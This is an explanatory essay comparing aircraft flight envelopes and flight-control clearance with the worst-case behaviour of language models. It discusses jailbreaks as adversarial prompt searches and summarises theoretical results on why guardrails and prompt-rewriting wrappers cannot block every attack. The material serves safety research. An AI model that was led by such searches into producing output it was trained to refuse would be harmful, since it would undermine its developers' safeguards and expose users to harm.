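# Worst-Case Behavior of Language Models and of Aircraft: Input Space, Adversaries and the Limits of an Operating Envelope

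## Flight envelopes, prompts and the meaning of worst case

A flight envelope is the region of speed, altitude, load factor and similar variables in which an aircraft may operate. Engineers calculate the envelope during design, test pilots explore it in flight, and regulators turn the test results into limits for crews. A large language model has no such envelope. It accepts any text up to a maximum length, and some users look for text that makes it misbehave.

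The worst case for a wing is fairly definite. It is the largest load that any permitted combination of speed and maneuver can put on the wing. A language model's worst case would have to be the most harmful answer that any permitted text can draw out, and people disagree about whether that harm can be bounded. The disagreement depends on a distinction from probability theory, which is easier to understand with some background on both machines.

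### Two pictures of one envelope

Engineers usually draw the envelope as two charts. One plots altitude against Mach number, the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the local speed of sound. The permitted region looks roughly like an upside-down U, and a different physical effect limits each side.

The left edge of the envelope is set by the stall. A wing's lift grows with air density and with the square of speed, so below a certain speed the wing cannot carry the aircraft's weight, however far the pilot raises the nose. That speed rises as the air thins, so the edge leans to the right with altitude. The top edge is where the engines no longer have enough thrust to climb.

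The right-hand side has two parts. At low altitude, where the air is dense, the limit comes from dynamic pressure, which determines how hard the air pushes on the structure. It is given by q = ½ρV², where ρ is air density and V is the aircraft's speed through the air. Air at 33,000 feet has about a third of its sea-level density, so an airliner flying at its usual cruising speed near the ground would meet about three times the pressure. At higher altitudes, the aircraft reaches its Mach number limit first. Air speeds up as it passes over the wing, becomes supersonic in places and forms shock waves. According to AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, the shock wave moves aft as speed rises and can shift the center of lift aft too, which pitches the aircraft unexpectedly. If the shock wave reaches the control surfaces, their behavior can become unpredictable. Disturbed airflow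 also shakes the airframe, which pilots call buffet.

Buffet can occur at the slow edge of the envelope as well as the fast one, and the two edges get closer together as altitude increases. Pilots call the point where they meet the coffin corner. On the U-2, an American reconnaissance aircraft that routinely flew there, the margin between too slow and too fast could shrink to about 5 knots.

The other chart, the V-n diagram, plots load factor against airspeed. Load factor, n, is lift divided by weight: 1 in level flight, 2 in a level turn at 60 degrees of bank. Its left edge is again the stall, now as a curve. If the wing can just support the aircraft at the stall speed V_S, and lift grows with the square of speed, then the greatest load factor it can produce at speed V is

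n = (V / V_S)²

At twice the stall speed, the wing can generate four times the aircraft's weight, which is more than an airliner's structure has to bear, so a flat line cuts off the curve. Under the US rules for large aircraft in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the positive limit must be at least 2.1 + 24,000/(W + 10,000), where W is the maximum takeoff weight in pounds. Regardless of the formula, the limit may not fall below 2.5 and need not exceed 3.8. The formula reaches 2.5 at 50,000 pounds, so that minimum applies to every large airliner. The negative limit is at least −1 up to the design cruising speed, then shrinks steadily to zero at the design dive speed, which forms the right-hand edge of the envelope.

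The curve and the flat line cross at V_S√n, about 1.6 times the stall speed when n is 2.5. Below that speed, a single pull on the controls stalls the wing before overloading it. But the FAA, the US aviation regulator, amended its rules to clarify that several large control inputs in a row can endanger the structure even at or below the maneuvering speed. Structural safety therefore depends on the pilot's inputs over time, which the diagram doesn't show, as well as on the aircraft's position on the diagram.

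Limit load is the largest load that the manufacturer expects the aircraft to meet in service, and the structure must carry it without harmful permanent deformation. Ultimate load is limit load multiplied by a factor of safety, normally 1.5, and the structure must carry it for at least three seconds without failing. A wing with a limit load factor of 2.5 must therefore survive roughly the loads of a 3.75 g pull-up, though it may be too damaged to fly again.

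A margin of this sort is useful because conditions just past the edge resemble conditions just inside it. According to AOPA, Mach effects build up gradually, and exceeding the Mach limit by a few hundredths does not use up the pilot's control margins. If behavior could change completely from one point to the next, a factor of 1.5 would provide little protection.

The US rules also require the manufacturer to meet the strength requirements at every combination of airspeed and load factor on and within the diagram's boundary, and to examine enough points to be sure of having found the maximum load on each part of the structure. Engineers can examine only finitely many points, so they rely on physics to infer the loads between them.

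### From first flight to operating limits

In envelope expansion, pilots first fly a new aircraft in conditions that engineers understand well, then move towards the design limits in steps. According to Kitplanes' *The Envelope, Please*, they usually establish that the aircraft is controllable and reasonably stable in normal flight, then measure its stall, climb, glide and cruise performance, and only then test other weights, balance conditions and load factors. With the first aircraft of its kind, they also have to find out whether the airframe withstands its design loads.

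The X-59, an experimental aircraft with which NASA hopes to replace the sonic boom with a quiet thump, shows the pace of such a program. Its first flight, in October 2025, reached 230 mph and 12,000 feet, according to RTTNews' *NASA's Quiet Supersonic Aircraft Makes Highest And Fastest Flight* (2026). Experimental aircraft typically make their earliest flights with the landing gear down, according to NASA. A pilot first flew the X-59 with the gear up on April 3, 2026, at up to 20,000 feet and about 460 mph. Later that month it reached 43,000 feet and Mach 0.95. The pilots then returned to lower and slower conditions to gather more data, while strain gauges throughout the airframe recorded the forces on the structure and its response. NASA (2026) reported that the team reviewed the results in late May, before attempting supersonic flight.

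In June the X-59 flew at Mach 1.1 and performed as expected. Within days it flew at Mach 1.4 and 55,000 feet, the conditions NASA needs for its research flights over US communities (NASA, 2026). AVweb's *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft* (2026) reports that by late October it had made 41 flights and reached Mach 1.53 and more than 56,000 feet. The planned maximum is Mach 1.6 and 60,000 feet. At every step engineers could compare the measurements with their predictions, and a poor match would have given them a reason to stop while the aircraft was still in familiar conditions.

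For an aircraft that will carry passengers, the results become operating limits. EASA's *CS 25.1503 Airspeed limitations*, from the European rules for large aircraft, and the paragraphs that follow it describe how this is done. The manufacturer sets a maximum operating speed that crews may not deliberately exceed except in authorized test or training flights. This speed may not be higher than the design cruising speed, and it must be far enough below the dive speed to make accidentally exceeding the dive speed highly improbable.

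The US rules allow two ways to set the margin between cruising speed and dive speed. The manufacturer can keep the cruising speed at or below 80 percent of the dive speed. Alternatively, engineers can calculate how much speed a cruising aircraft gains if an upset puts it on a path 7.5 degrees below its original one for 20 seconds before the pilot pulls up at 1.5 g. The margin must then cover that gain, and also variations in the atmosphere, instruments and manufacture.

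Load factor limits similarly come from the V-n diagram. EASA's rule limits altitude, temperature and wind to the extremes at which the manufacturer has shown compliance, so pilots may not fly in conditions beyond them.

### What a language model receives and returns

A language model works with tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Its developer fixes the list of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, which in recent models typically has between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand entries. Software splits the incoming text into tokens and replaces each with its number on the list, so the model receives a sequence of whole numbers. Besides the user's latest message, that sequence usually includes the developer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and any documents or web pages the software has fetched.

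The context window is the largest number of tokens that a language model can take into account at once. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, has a window of 1,047,576 tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. The input space is the set of all token sequences that fit in the window, and it is far too large to test in full.

The model returns a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, as an estimate of which token should come next. The surrounding software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. This is sampling, and it continues until the model produces a special token that ends the answer or the answer reaches a length limit. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, y_T are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step:

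P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less adventurous. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token.

Because a language model samples its answers, each prompt has an elicitation probability, the chance that the answer shows some specified behavior. A prompt that produces a forbidden answer 1 percent of the time will usually look harmless when tried once, but over a hundred tries it has about a 63 percent chance of producing at least one such answer (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

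Speed and altitude have no obvious counterpart in a language model's input. Token numbers are only labels, so token 5,001 need not be related to token 5,000. A tester who wanted to start in the middle of the envelope and work outwards would first have to define what makes one prompt farther out than another.

### Average failure and worst failure

The distinction behind the dispute is easy to write down. Let X be a set of inputs and f(x) the probability that the system fails on input x. For a language model, that is the elicitation probability of the behavior its developer wants to prevent. Let D be a probability distribution over X that describes how often each input turns up, for instance in ordinary use. Typical-case behavior concerns the average:

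E_{x∼D}[f(x)] = Σ D(x) · f(x), summed over every x in X

Worst-case behavior concerns the maximum:

max f(x), taken over every x in X

The average weights each failure by how often its input occurs, while the maximum ignores frequency. The average can never exceed the maximum, but it can be much smaller. Since D(x) · f(x) is one term of the sum, f(x) can be at most the average divided by D(x). This bound is informative for common inputs, but for an input that almost never occurs in ordinary use, D(x) is so small that the bound is 1 or more and rules nothing out.

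Suppose a keypad lock should stay shut at night whatever nine-digit code anyone enters, but a defect makes it open for exactly one code. There are a billion codes, so if people enter them at random, the average failure probability is one in a billion, and a tester who tried a million random codes would have about one chance in a thousand of finding the defect. The worst-case failure probability is 1, because the lock always opens for that one code. If somebody posts the code online, the distribution of inputs changes, and anyone who wants to get in can do so at the first attempt even though the lock itself is the same.

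An adversary is someone who chooses inputs to cause a failure, which in the notation above means replacing D with a distribution concentrated on whatever inputs work. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A single jailbreak gives a lower bound on the worst-case failure probability. If it works nine times in ten, that probability is at least 0.9. An upper bound is harder to establish. A certificate is a proved upper bound on failure, a known number u such that f(x) ≤ u for every input x in a stated set X. A long search that finds no jailbreak is not a certificate, and neither is a low failure rate in ordinary use.

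Aircraft designers have to look for the gust that would strain a particular wing most, even though no adversary chooses the gusts that the wing meets in flight. The US rules set a reference gust speed, 56 feet per second at sea level for the middle range of design speeds, and require engineers to try enough gust lengths between 30 and 350 feet to find the critical response for each load. The engineers search for the worst case as an adversary would, but only within a narrow range that regulators have fixed in advance.

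The aviation rules use both measures, maximum and probability. The manufacturer has to deal with the maximum within the envelope and make excursions past the dive speed rare. This approach depends on a boundary that crews want to stay inside. A chatbot that accepts any text has no such boundary for its users, because every prompt that fits the context window is permitted, including those that an adversary spent a month looking for.

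People disagree about whether an operating envelope can bound the worst output of a language model. Some argue that no envelope can do so for a model that accepts any text, because adversaries can search a space of prompts that nobody can chart or exhaust. Others argue that aircraft testing has the same problem, since pilot inputs and uncertain parameters also make a complete check impossible, and that AI developers could learn from the methods engineers use to manage it. A third group proposes bounding the outputs instead of the inputs, so that even the worst answer can do only limited damage.

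## The case that no envelope can bound a model open to any text

The usual argument against an envelope for language models starts from the enormous number of possible prompts, but it also requires two other premises. Text has no known equivalent of the smoothness that lets engineers infer what happens between test points, and adversaries choose their inputs. Without these premises, the number of prompts proves little.

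### Counting flight conditions and prompts

Suppose an engineer checks an airliner at 50 speeds, 50 altitudes, 20 masses and 20 positions of the center of gravity. That makes 50 × 50 × 20 × 20 = 1,000,000 combinations. If each takes one second to simulate, a single computer would finish in under twelve days.

A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 200,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁵³⁰, different prompts of exactly 100 tokens (about 70 English words). If a billion computers had each checked a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang, they would have checked fewer than 10³⁶. For a context window of a million tokens, the number of possible prompts has more than five million digits.

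The set of possible inputs is still finite, and a tester can check all of it if the model is small enough. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) trained a toy model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a context window of three. It has only 14 possible inputs, so they could write out its complete behavior as a table. The same table for GPT-3 (2020) would have about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero entries, while the model saw about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens in training.

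Most token sequences are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly follow at each position, 10¹⁰⁰ prompts would remain, and an adversary can use gibberish too. A more serious objection to comparing counts is that a flight envelope contains infinitely many conditions, because speed and altitude vary continuously. The million points are only the ones the engineer chose to test. If the number of possible inputs alone determined how hard a machine is to test, the aircraft would be harder to test than the model.

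### Why a grid is enough for a wing

The engineer can get away with a million points because loads and handling mostly change gradually from one condition to the next. Suppose that the quantity of interest, f, changes by at most L per unit of distance:

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ L · distance(x₁, x₂)

Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz bound, and the smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant. Let the region have width W in each of d directions, after rescaling the variables to make them comparable, and let t be the error that the engineer will tolerate. If grid points are t/L apart, every condition lies within t/L of one of them, taking distance to mean the largest difference in any single variable. The value of f at that condition can then differ from the value at the grid point by at most L · (t/L) = t. Each direction needs about LW/t points, so the whole region needs about

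(LW/t)ᵈ

If the worst value on the grid is m, no condition in the region can be worse than m + t. The engineer can therefore bound infinitely many conditions with finitely many tests, and a safety factor leaves room for the error t.

The number of tests needed depends on both dimension and smoothness. If LW/t is 50, two variables need 2,500 points, four need 6.25 million and a hundred need about 10¹⁷⁰. But if f varies so little that LW/t is 1, a single test is enough in any number of dimensions. A large input space makes a grid impractical only if behavior within it is also rough. Aircraft behavior is fairly smooth, so a grid is practical in flight testing as long as the list of variables stays short.

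### What could replace smoothness for text

To use the formula on a language model, a tester needs a distance between prompts over which behavior changes slowly. The simplest one counts the positions at which two prompts have different tokens, but it fails because a one-word change can require a very different response. If "safe" changes to "unsafe" in a question about which medicines are safe to combine, a competent model must change its answer. It may also have to answer one request and refuse another that differs by a word. Such abrupt changes are part of understanding language, so a developer cannot simply train a model to avoid them.

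If changing one token can move the elicitation probability from 0 to 1, then L is 1 per token. A tolerance of 0.1 then requires every possible prompt to be within a tenth of a token of a tested prompt. Since different prompts differ by at least one token, the grid has to contain all 10⁵³⁰ prompts.

Distances inside the model look more promising. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the distance between two embeddings can be measured. The model then applies self-attention, which lets each position in the text draw on other positions. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that the standard form of self-attention has no finite L if embeddings can be arbitrarily large. Real vocabularies are finite, however, so their embeddings are bounded, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*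 (2025) treats the restriction to bounded inputs as minor in practice. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that L for self-attention on bounded inputs grows at most like the square root of the sequence length, up to a constant factor. A prompt 10,000 times as long would raise that upper bound about a hundredfold.

So a finite L exists, but the grid is useful only if L is also small. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained models of 145 million parameters, tiny by current standards, while keeping L for the whole network within a chosen bound. With a bound of 10, the model predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21.2 percent of the time, against 39.4 percent for an unconstrained model. To match the unconstrained model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. With that bound, W equal to t and only 100 dimensions,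 the grid formula gives 10²⁶⁴⁰⁰ test points, far more than the number of possible 100-token prompts.

The true constant may be much lower, because Newhouse and colleagues obtained their figure by combining separate bounds for each component, as if every layer amplified a change as much as possible. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model, which suggests that the bounded model operates far below its theoretical worst case. But computing a network's exact constant is computationally hard, and a tester cannot certify a model using a constant that is only likely to be small. The conflict between smoothness and accuracy was milder at a smaller scale, where a model of 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, reached 60 percent accuracy with a bound below 2. Even that bound only limits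 how much the output can change with the distance between embeddings, which need not match differences in meaning.

Researchers who study image classifiers have a more useful measure of distance. They typically let the attacker change each pixel only slightly, for instance by 8/255 of its range, so that the picture looks the same to a person and its correct label doesn't change. Smoothness is plainly desirable there. Newhouse and colleagues compared two small classifiers, both about 45 percent accurate, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The smoother classifier's accuracy fell more slowly as the alterations grew.

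Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on research into attacks on machine learning, explain why this device doesn't carry over to jailbreaks. An image's correct label depends on what it shows, so an attacker who replaces a cat with a dog hasn't fooled the classifier. A ban on harmful output applies whatever the prompt, so the attacker has no original prompt to stay close to, and researchers almost always allow any input. Some researchers are more hopeful for the same reason, arguing that never producing certain outputs, in any context, is a simpler task than labeling every picture correctly. Rando and colleagues answer that harmful knowledge can take so many forms that it is hard even to define what the model must never produce. They add that the image problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, even though the region around each picture is small and well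 defined.

The grid formula also requires a tester to measure f correctly at each point. Engineers can measure the load on a wing, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and researchers often leave the judgment to another language model, which makes mistakes.

### What an adversary changes

A developer can still measure average behavior, because the sample size needed to estimate an average doesn't depend on how many inputs exist. Ten thousand conversations drawn at random from ordinary use will usually give the failure rate to within about one percentage point, whether users choose among a thousand prompts or 10⁵³⁰.

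The gaps between tested prompts matter much more when someone looks for them, as with the faulty keypad lock. Without smoothness, the tester can't rule out bad regions between the tested points, and their rarity gives little protection against an adversary who searches for them.

Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may in general be harder to attack, but regard this as progress on average-case vulnerabilities. They think the field has made barely any progress on the worst case, and that most models still produce harmful output under attack.

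The argument so far shows only that testers have no way to derive a bound for all prompts from tests of finitely many. Such a bound might still exist, and several researchers have tried to prove that it doesn't.

### The statistical argument

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) divide a prompt into a concept (its subject matter) and a query (the wording around it). They let the adversary change the query but not the concept. They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, and that the query affects only how probable each one is.

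They begin with pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to imitate a large body of text. Let α be the share of training prompts whose concept is harmful, and let e be the model's average error in imitating the data, on a scale from 0 to 1. Errors on harmful prompts enter that average with weight α, so the average error on harmful prompts alone can be at most

e / α

The theorem also bounds e by the error on the training sample plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. If e is 0.01 and a tenth of the prompts are harmful, the error on the harmful ones is at most 0.1, so a model that imitates its data well also imitates the harmful part well. If only one percent are harmful, the bound rises to 1 and guarantees nothing. Filtering harmful text out of the training data therefore weakens this step of the argument.

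After pretraining, developers train the model to refuse. Su and colleagues assume that this makes harmful answers improbable without eliminating them, and the usual training method gives them a reason. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people prefer, but penalizes the model for drifting away from its earlier self. The ideal solution to that trade-off has the form

P_new(y | x) ∝ P_old(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

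where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty. An exponential is never zero, so every answer that was possible before training remains possible afterwards.

Possibility alone is a weak result, because a model that gives every token some probability can produce any text at all if someone samples it often enough. Su and colleagues therefore count a prompt as a jailbreak only if the total probability of harmful answers reaches a threshold p, which means that the adversary needs about 1/p attempts. They represent the model's response to a prompt as a point in a space with one coordinate for each of n possible answers, the coordinate being that answer's probability. In one part of this space, the harmful zone, harmful answers have a total probability of at least p. By rewording the query, the adversary can move the point a distance of up to ε towards that zone. The adversary then finds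 a jailbreak with probability at least

1 − γ · (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The value of a increases with the number of harmful answers among the n. The factor γ measures how densely training has packed models into the region from which the adversary can't succeed, compared with spreading them evenly over the whole space.

The proof compares volumes and shows that, as n grows, the share of the space more than ε away from the harmful zone shrinks toward zero, an effect related to concentration of measure. With 10,001 possible answers, a = 0 and ε = 0.05, that share is 1 − Φ(5), or about three in ten million.

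Much then depends on γ, because training doesn't scatter models evenly. If it packs them into the unreachable region about 3.5 million times more densely than an even spread would, the bound in this example falls to zero and the theorem no longer guarantees a jailbreak. Su and colleagues acknowledge this by restricting the conclusion of their theorem, titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable", to models that aren't concentrated in an extremely safe area, but they don't show whether real training achieves such concentration. They assume that rewording can move the response by ε, which a skeptic would want them to derive. They also say their framework may not fully cover multi-turn conversations.

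They did use their analysis to propose a way to make training safer. When they penalize the new model for drifting on a harmful prompt, they measure the drift from the earlier model's response to a safer version of that prompt. Averaged over eleven attack settings, the attack success rate fell from 42.0 to 37.0 percent on one standard set of harmful requests and from 28.4 to 20.9 percent on another. So even if some jailbreak is unavoidable, how the developer trains the model can still affect how often attacks succeed.

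### The argument from incompleteness

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, aims to establish a result similar to Gödel's incompleteness theorem for guardrails, the filters and policies that determine which prompts a system will accept. Gödel's theorem states that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof.

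He first imagines a system that takes prompts of any length. If it had only finitely many unacceptable prompts, one of them would be the longest. But adding harmless text to that prompt would produce a longer unacceptable one, so there must be infinitely many. This step is sound, but an infinite set can be easy to recognize. For example, a one-line rule that blocks every prompt containing a particular word blocks infinitely many prompts.

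The main theorem adapts a proof by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It concerns the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n", where x is an unacceptable prompt and n is a number. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts. A program can search through all prompts and all proofs and output the first x for which it finds a proof of the statement. Apart from a fixed part, this program contains only the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, so for large n the program is shorter than n. If it found such an x, it would output x despite being shorter than n, contradicting the proof it had found. The search therefore never succeeds, and the statement is true of many prompts but can't be proved for any of them.

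Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the proof doesn't show that. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and a filter doesn't need that length to classify x as a harmful request. The theorem also doesn't require the filter to let acceptable prompts through. A filter that rejects every prompt stops every adversarial one, so any real impossibility has to come from the need to keep the system useful.

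Real context windows are finite, which weakens the argument further. In a finite set, a complete list of unacceptable prompts exists in principle, and a filter could check each prompt against it. Vassilev gives a finite version of his theorem with two cases. In one, the statement about program length is false, and the theorem holds only because no checker can verify a falsehood. The other repeats the earlier proof and has the same gap between program length and harm. Vassilev is more persuasive when he observes that Earth does not have enough resources to test every string that fits in a modern window. This observation repeats the counting argument, which does not depend on Gödel's results.

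A filter can also fail because recognizing an adversarial prompt takes too long. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) constructs a language model and a source of adversarial prompts that filters cannot detect with a feasible amount of computation.

### The defense trilemma

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) makes usefulness part of the problem. It studies wrappers, which are programs that rewrite a prompt before the language model reads it. Let f(x) score how far the model's behavior on prompt x departs from what its developer wants, and call a prompt safe if its score is below a threshold τ. A wrapper D replaces x with D(x). It is continuous if similar prompts lead to similar rewrites, utility-preserving if it leaves every safe prompt unchanged (D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ), and complete if the rewritten prompt is always safe (f(D(x))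 < τ for every x).

Their theorem states that no wrapper can be continuous, utility-preserving and complete at the same time. It assumes that f is continuous, that both safe and unsafe prompts exist, and that the prompt space is connected, which roughly means that it is all in one piece. (The space must also satisfy a mild technical condition that keeps distinct points apart.)

The proof is easiest to follow when prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1. Let the score be f(x) = x and the threshold τ be 0.5. The wrapper has to leave every prompt below 0.5 unchanged, including 0.4, 0.49 and 0.4999. Because the wrapper is continuous, it must leave 0.5 unchanged too. But the score there is 0.5, which is not below the threshold, so the wrapper is incomplete.

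The general proof follows the same steps. The points that a continuous wrapper leaves unchanged form a closed set, one that contains its own edge, and every safe prompt is in that set. The safe region is open, and in a connected space an open region that is neither empty nor the whole space can't contain its own edge. So at least one point on the edge of the safe region has a score of exactly τ, and the wrapper leaves that point unchanged.

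Dropping any one of the conditions removes the contradiction. On the same line, a wrapper that sends every prompt from 0.5 upwards to 0 is complete and utility-preserving, but it is discontinuous at 0.5. A wrapper that sends every prompt to 0 is continuous and complete, but it doesn't preserve utility, because every user gets the same answer. If the space consists of two separate points, one safe and one unsafe, a wrapper can send both to the safe one and be continuous, complete and utility-preserving.

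Those exceptions apply to many real systems. A filter that either passes a prompt on or replaces it with a refusal is discontinuous by design, and Bhatt and colleagues exclude hard blocklists and other discontinuous defenses from their theorem. Real prompts are also discrete, with nothing halfway between two neighboring token sequences. Bhatt and colleagues reply that one can always draw a continuous surface through a finite set of observed scores, and that the theorem holds for every such surface. But a wrapper receives only real prompts, and the theorem's failure point may lie between them.

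Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for finite sets, which does not require continuity. If a wrapper D is complete and utility-preserving, it turns any unsafe prompt u into a safe prompt D(u), and it leaves D(u) unchanged when a user types it directly. The two different prompts u and D(u) therefore produce the same output. Such a wrapper must merge some prompts and lose the information that distinguished them. Bhatt and colleagues describe this as how the defense works, not as a failure. Anyone who wants to detect attacks therefore has to do so before the wrapper rewrites the prompt.

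Even in the continuous case, the unavoidable failure might be a single prompt whose score is exactly at the threshold. A further theorem gives conditions under which a whole region stays unsafe. Let z be the unchanged point on the boundary. Suppose that the wrapper stretches distances by at most a factor K, and that f changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance along the path on which the wrapper moves a prompt. The wrapper can move x by at most K + 1 times its distance from z, so it can lower the score of x by at most

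ℓ(K + 1) · distance(x, z)

If the score rises from the boundary at a rate G greater than ℓ(K + 1), some prompts just beyond z remain unsafe after the rewrite.

Bhatt and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model. They arranged prompts on a 25 by 25 grid according to two features of their wording and had another model score the answers. Of the 82 cells they filled, 66 were unsafe. They then simulated wrappers by moving points around the grid, without rewriting any prompts. A smooth wrapper that met the theorem's conditions left 68 cells unsafe, including all three that the theorem had predicted would stay unsafe. Wrappers that did not have to be continuous left 55 cells unsafe when they could move a point by one grid step, 3 with five steps, and none with eight. The experiment is consistent with the theorem and shows how much depends on continuity. A newer model, GPT-5 mini,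 never scored above the threshold of 0.5, so at that setting there was no unsafe region for the theorem to apply to. At a threshold of 0.3, half of its 14 filled cells were unsafe.

The theorems also leave out safety training, changes to the model's architecture, filters on its output and human review. Bhatt and colleagues warn against taking their results to mean that defending language models is futile. They recommend, among other things, setting the threshold so that behavior at the boundary is harmless, such as a polite refusal; the theorem then still holds, but the failure it guarantees does no damage.

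### Existence and the cost of finding

A proof that some jailbreak exists does not by itself give us reason to expect that anyone will find it. Vassilev notes that his proof gives attackers no method for constructing one, and advises developers to keep searching for new adversarial prompts and update their policies accordingly.

The size of the input space also hinders attackers. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out that the search space grows exponentially with the length of the prompt. Automated attacks typically succeeded well under 100 percent of the time, even against models without defenses, and skilled people still outperformed them. Rando and colleagues likewise describe automated search over text as extremely inefficient and close to random. If jailbreaks were as rare as the one bad code on a keypad with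 a hundred digits, their existence would hardly matter. People do find them by hand, so they can't be that rare in the places where people look, but how rare they are and how much effort a search takes have to be measured.

Bhatt and colleagues offer a rough model of an attacker and a defender. The defender divides each of d features of a prompt into N bins and checks all Nᵈ combinations. The attacker, who improves a score between 0 and 1 by at least δ at each step, needs at most 1/δ steps, however many features there are. With 25 bins and δ = 0.01, the defender's work is about 6 times the attacker's for two features and about 10¹² times for ten.

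The model assumes that the attacker always finds a next step that helps, which is doubtful given the poor record of automated search. It also assumes that the defender has to visit every cell. Bhatt and colleagues concede that a defense that learns from examples and generalizes may avoid the exponential effort. They also suggest reducing d by restricting the interface, for example with standardized prompt formats and shorter contexts. That would help most if behavior varies along only a few directions, however many tokens a prompt contains. The number of such directions is the effective dimension of the input space, and it can't be inferred from the number of possible prompts.

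## The case that aircraft testing meets the same problem and manages it

Flight test engineers have never been able to check every condition an aircraft might meet, and some of them think AI developers could borrow their methods. Michael O'Connor made this argument for general readers in *The Right Stuff for AI* (2023). O'Connor, then a US Space Force major on a fellowship at Georgetown University, had earlier worked as a flight test engineer for the Air Force.

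He recommends that AI testers adopt envelope expansion and use the results to set limits for ordinary users. Those limits would cover where people may use an AI system and which behaviors are acceptable, and software could enforce them or at least alert an operator when the system crosses one. He also wants standards that cover the machine and its user together. The US military's standard for flying qualities does this for aircraft, because an aircraft that is steady by itself can start to oscillate when a pilot reacts to its movements.

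O'Connor concedes that an AI's envelope may be "more complex and multi-dimensional" than an aircraft's, and that it may keep moving if the AI keeps learning. He also accepts that bad behavior can turn up well inside the boundary, because the same input can produce different outputs. He calls testing every use and every method of abuse a virtually infinite task. He doesn't know whether AI is hard to test by nature, or whether testers lack good instruments and the decades of experience that aviation has. He takes some hope from medicine, where researchers have learned a lot about the human body despite its complexity.

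O'Connor doesn't say which variables an AI's operating envelope would have. He says perceptive testing can reduce the risk, but he doesn't promise a bound on the worst output. Engineers who check flight control software provide stronger evidence for his side. They also search for rare and harmful inputs in a space too large to test exhaustively, and they have published results on how well their methods work.

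### What varies besides speed and altitude

Designers often make fighters unstable to improve agility and reduce drag. A pilot can't fly such an aircraft unaided, so a computer has to adjust the control surfaces continually, following a program called the flight control law. Before the first flight test, in a process called clearance, the manufacturer must show in simulation that the aircraft and its control law together meet a list of criteria for stability and handling.

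*Hybrid Optimisation Schemes for the Clearance of Flight Control Laws* (Menon, Bates and Postlethwaite, 2005) explains that engineers have to look for violations of each clearance criterion, and find the worst result, for every point of the envelope, every configuration of the aircraft and every combination of uncertain parameters. The uncertain parameters include mass, the position of the center of gravity, inertia (the aircraft's resistance to being turned), errors in the aerodynamic data and errors in the sensors that measure airspeed. Engineers also have to account for equipment failures. Where the results are poor, the manufacturer restricts how pilots may fly the aircraft.

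A recent example is an uncrewed solar aircraft that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) is developing to stay above 60,000 feet for months. It has a wingspan of about 27 meters and weighs 136 kilograms, so gusts affect it strongly. In *Verification and Clearance of a Flight Control System for High Altitude Long Endurance Aircraft* (2025), Weiser tested its control software in four main modes, from manual control to flight along a path that another computer supplies. He simulated gusts of three lengths from four directions, at three altitudes and four speeds, for a total of 144 gust encounters per valid combination of modes. He also simulated faults, such as a jammed aileron, a rudder stuck at the end of its travel and the loss of airspeed data. He left out an elevator stuck at the end of its travel because the aircraft would be lost immediately.

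About 96 percent of the tests passed. Some failures came from the automatic marking, which mistook the software's planned interventions for errors, but others were real, because a gust could push the aircraft past its limits before the controls could respond. In Weiser's case, the tests exercised every branch of the control software, but a later search still found conditions that drove the aircraft out of its envelope. AI developers can also measure this kind of coverage for ordinary software, but it reveals little about behavior because the same line of code can produce a good or a bad response depending on the numbers it receives.

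### Gridding

The traditional way to handle uncertain parameters is gridding. Engineers take the lowest and highest plausible value of each parameter, simulate every combination of these extremes, and repeat the process at a set of flight conditions. With k parameters and N flight conditions, they need

N · 2ᵏ

simulations, so each additional parameter doubles the work.

In *Optimisation-Based Clearance*, Varga calculated the computation needed for a simulated combat aircraft at eight combinations of speed and altitude, with 51 values of the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) for each. That makes 408 flight conditions, so five uncertain parameters require up to 13,056 evaluations and six require 26,112. One analysis with six parameters took about seven hours on his 400 MHz computer. Gridding his fuller list of parameters would have taken about 500 times as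 long, or roughly five months. A modern computer would be far faster, but a few more parameters would cancel the gain in speed.

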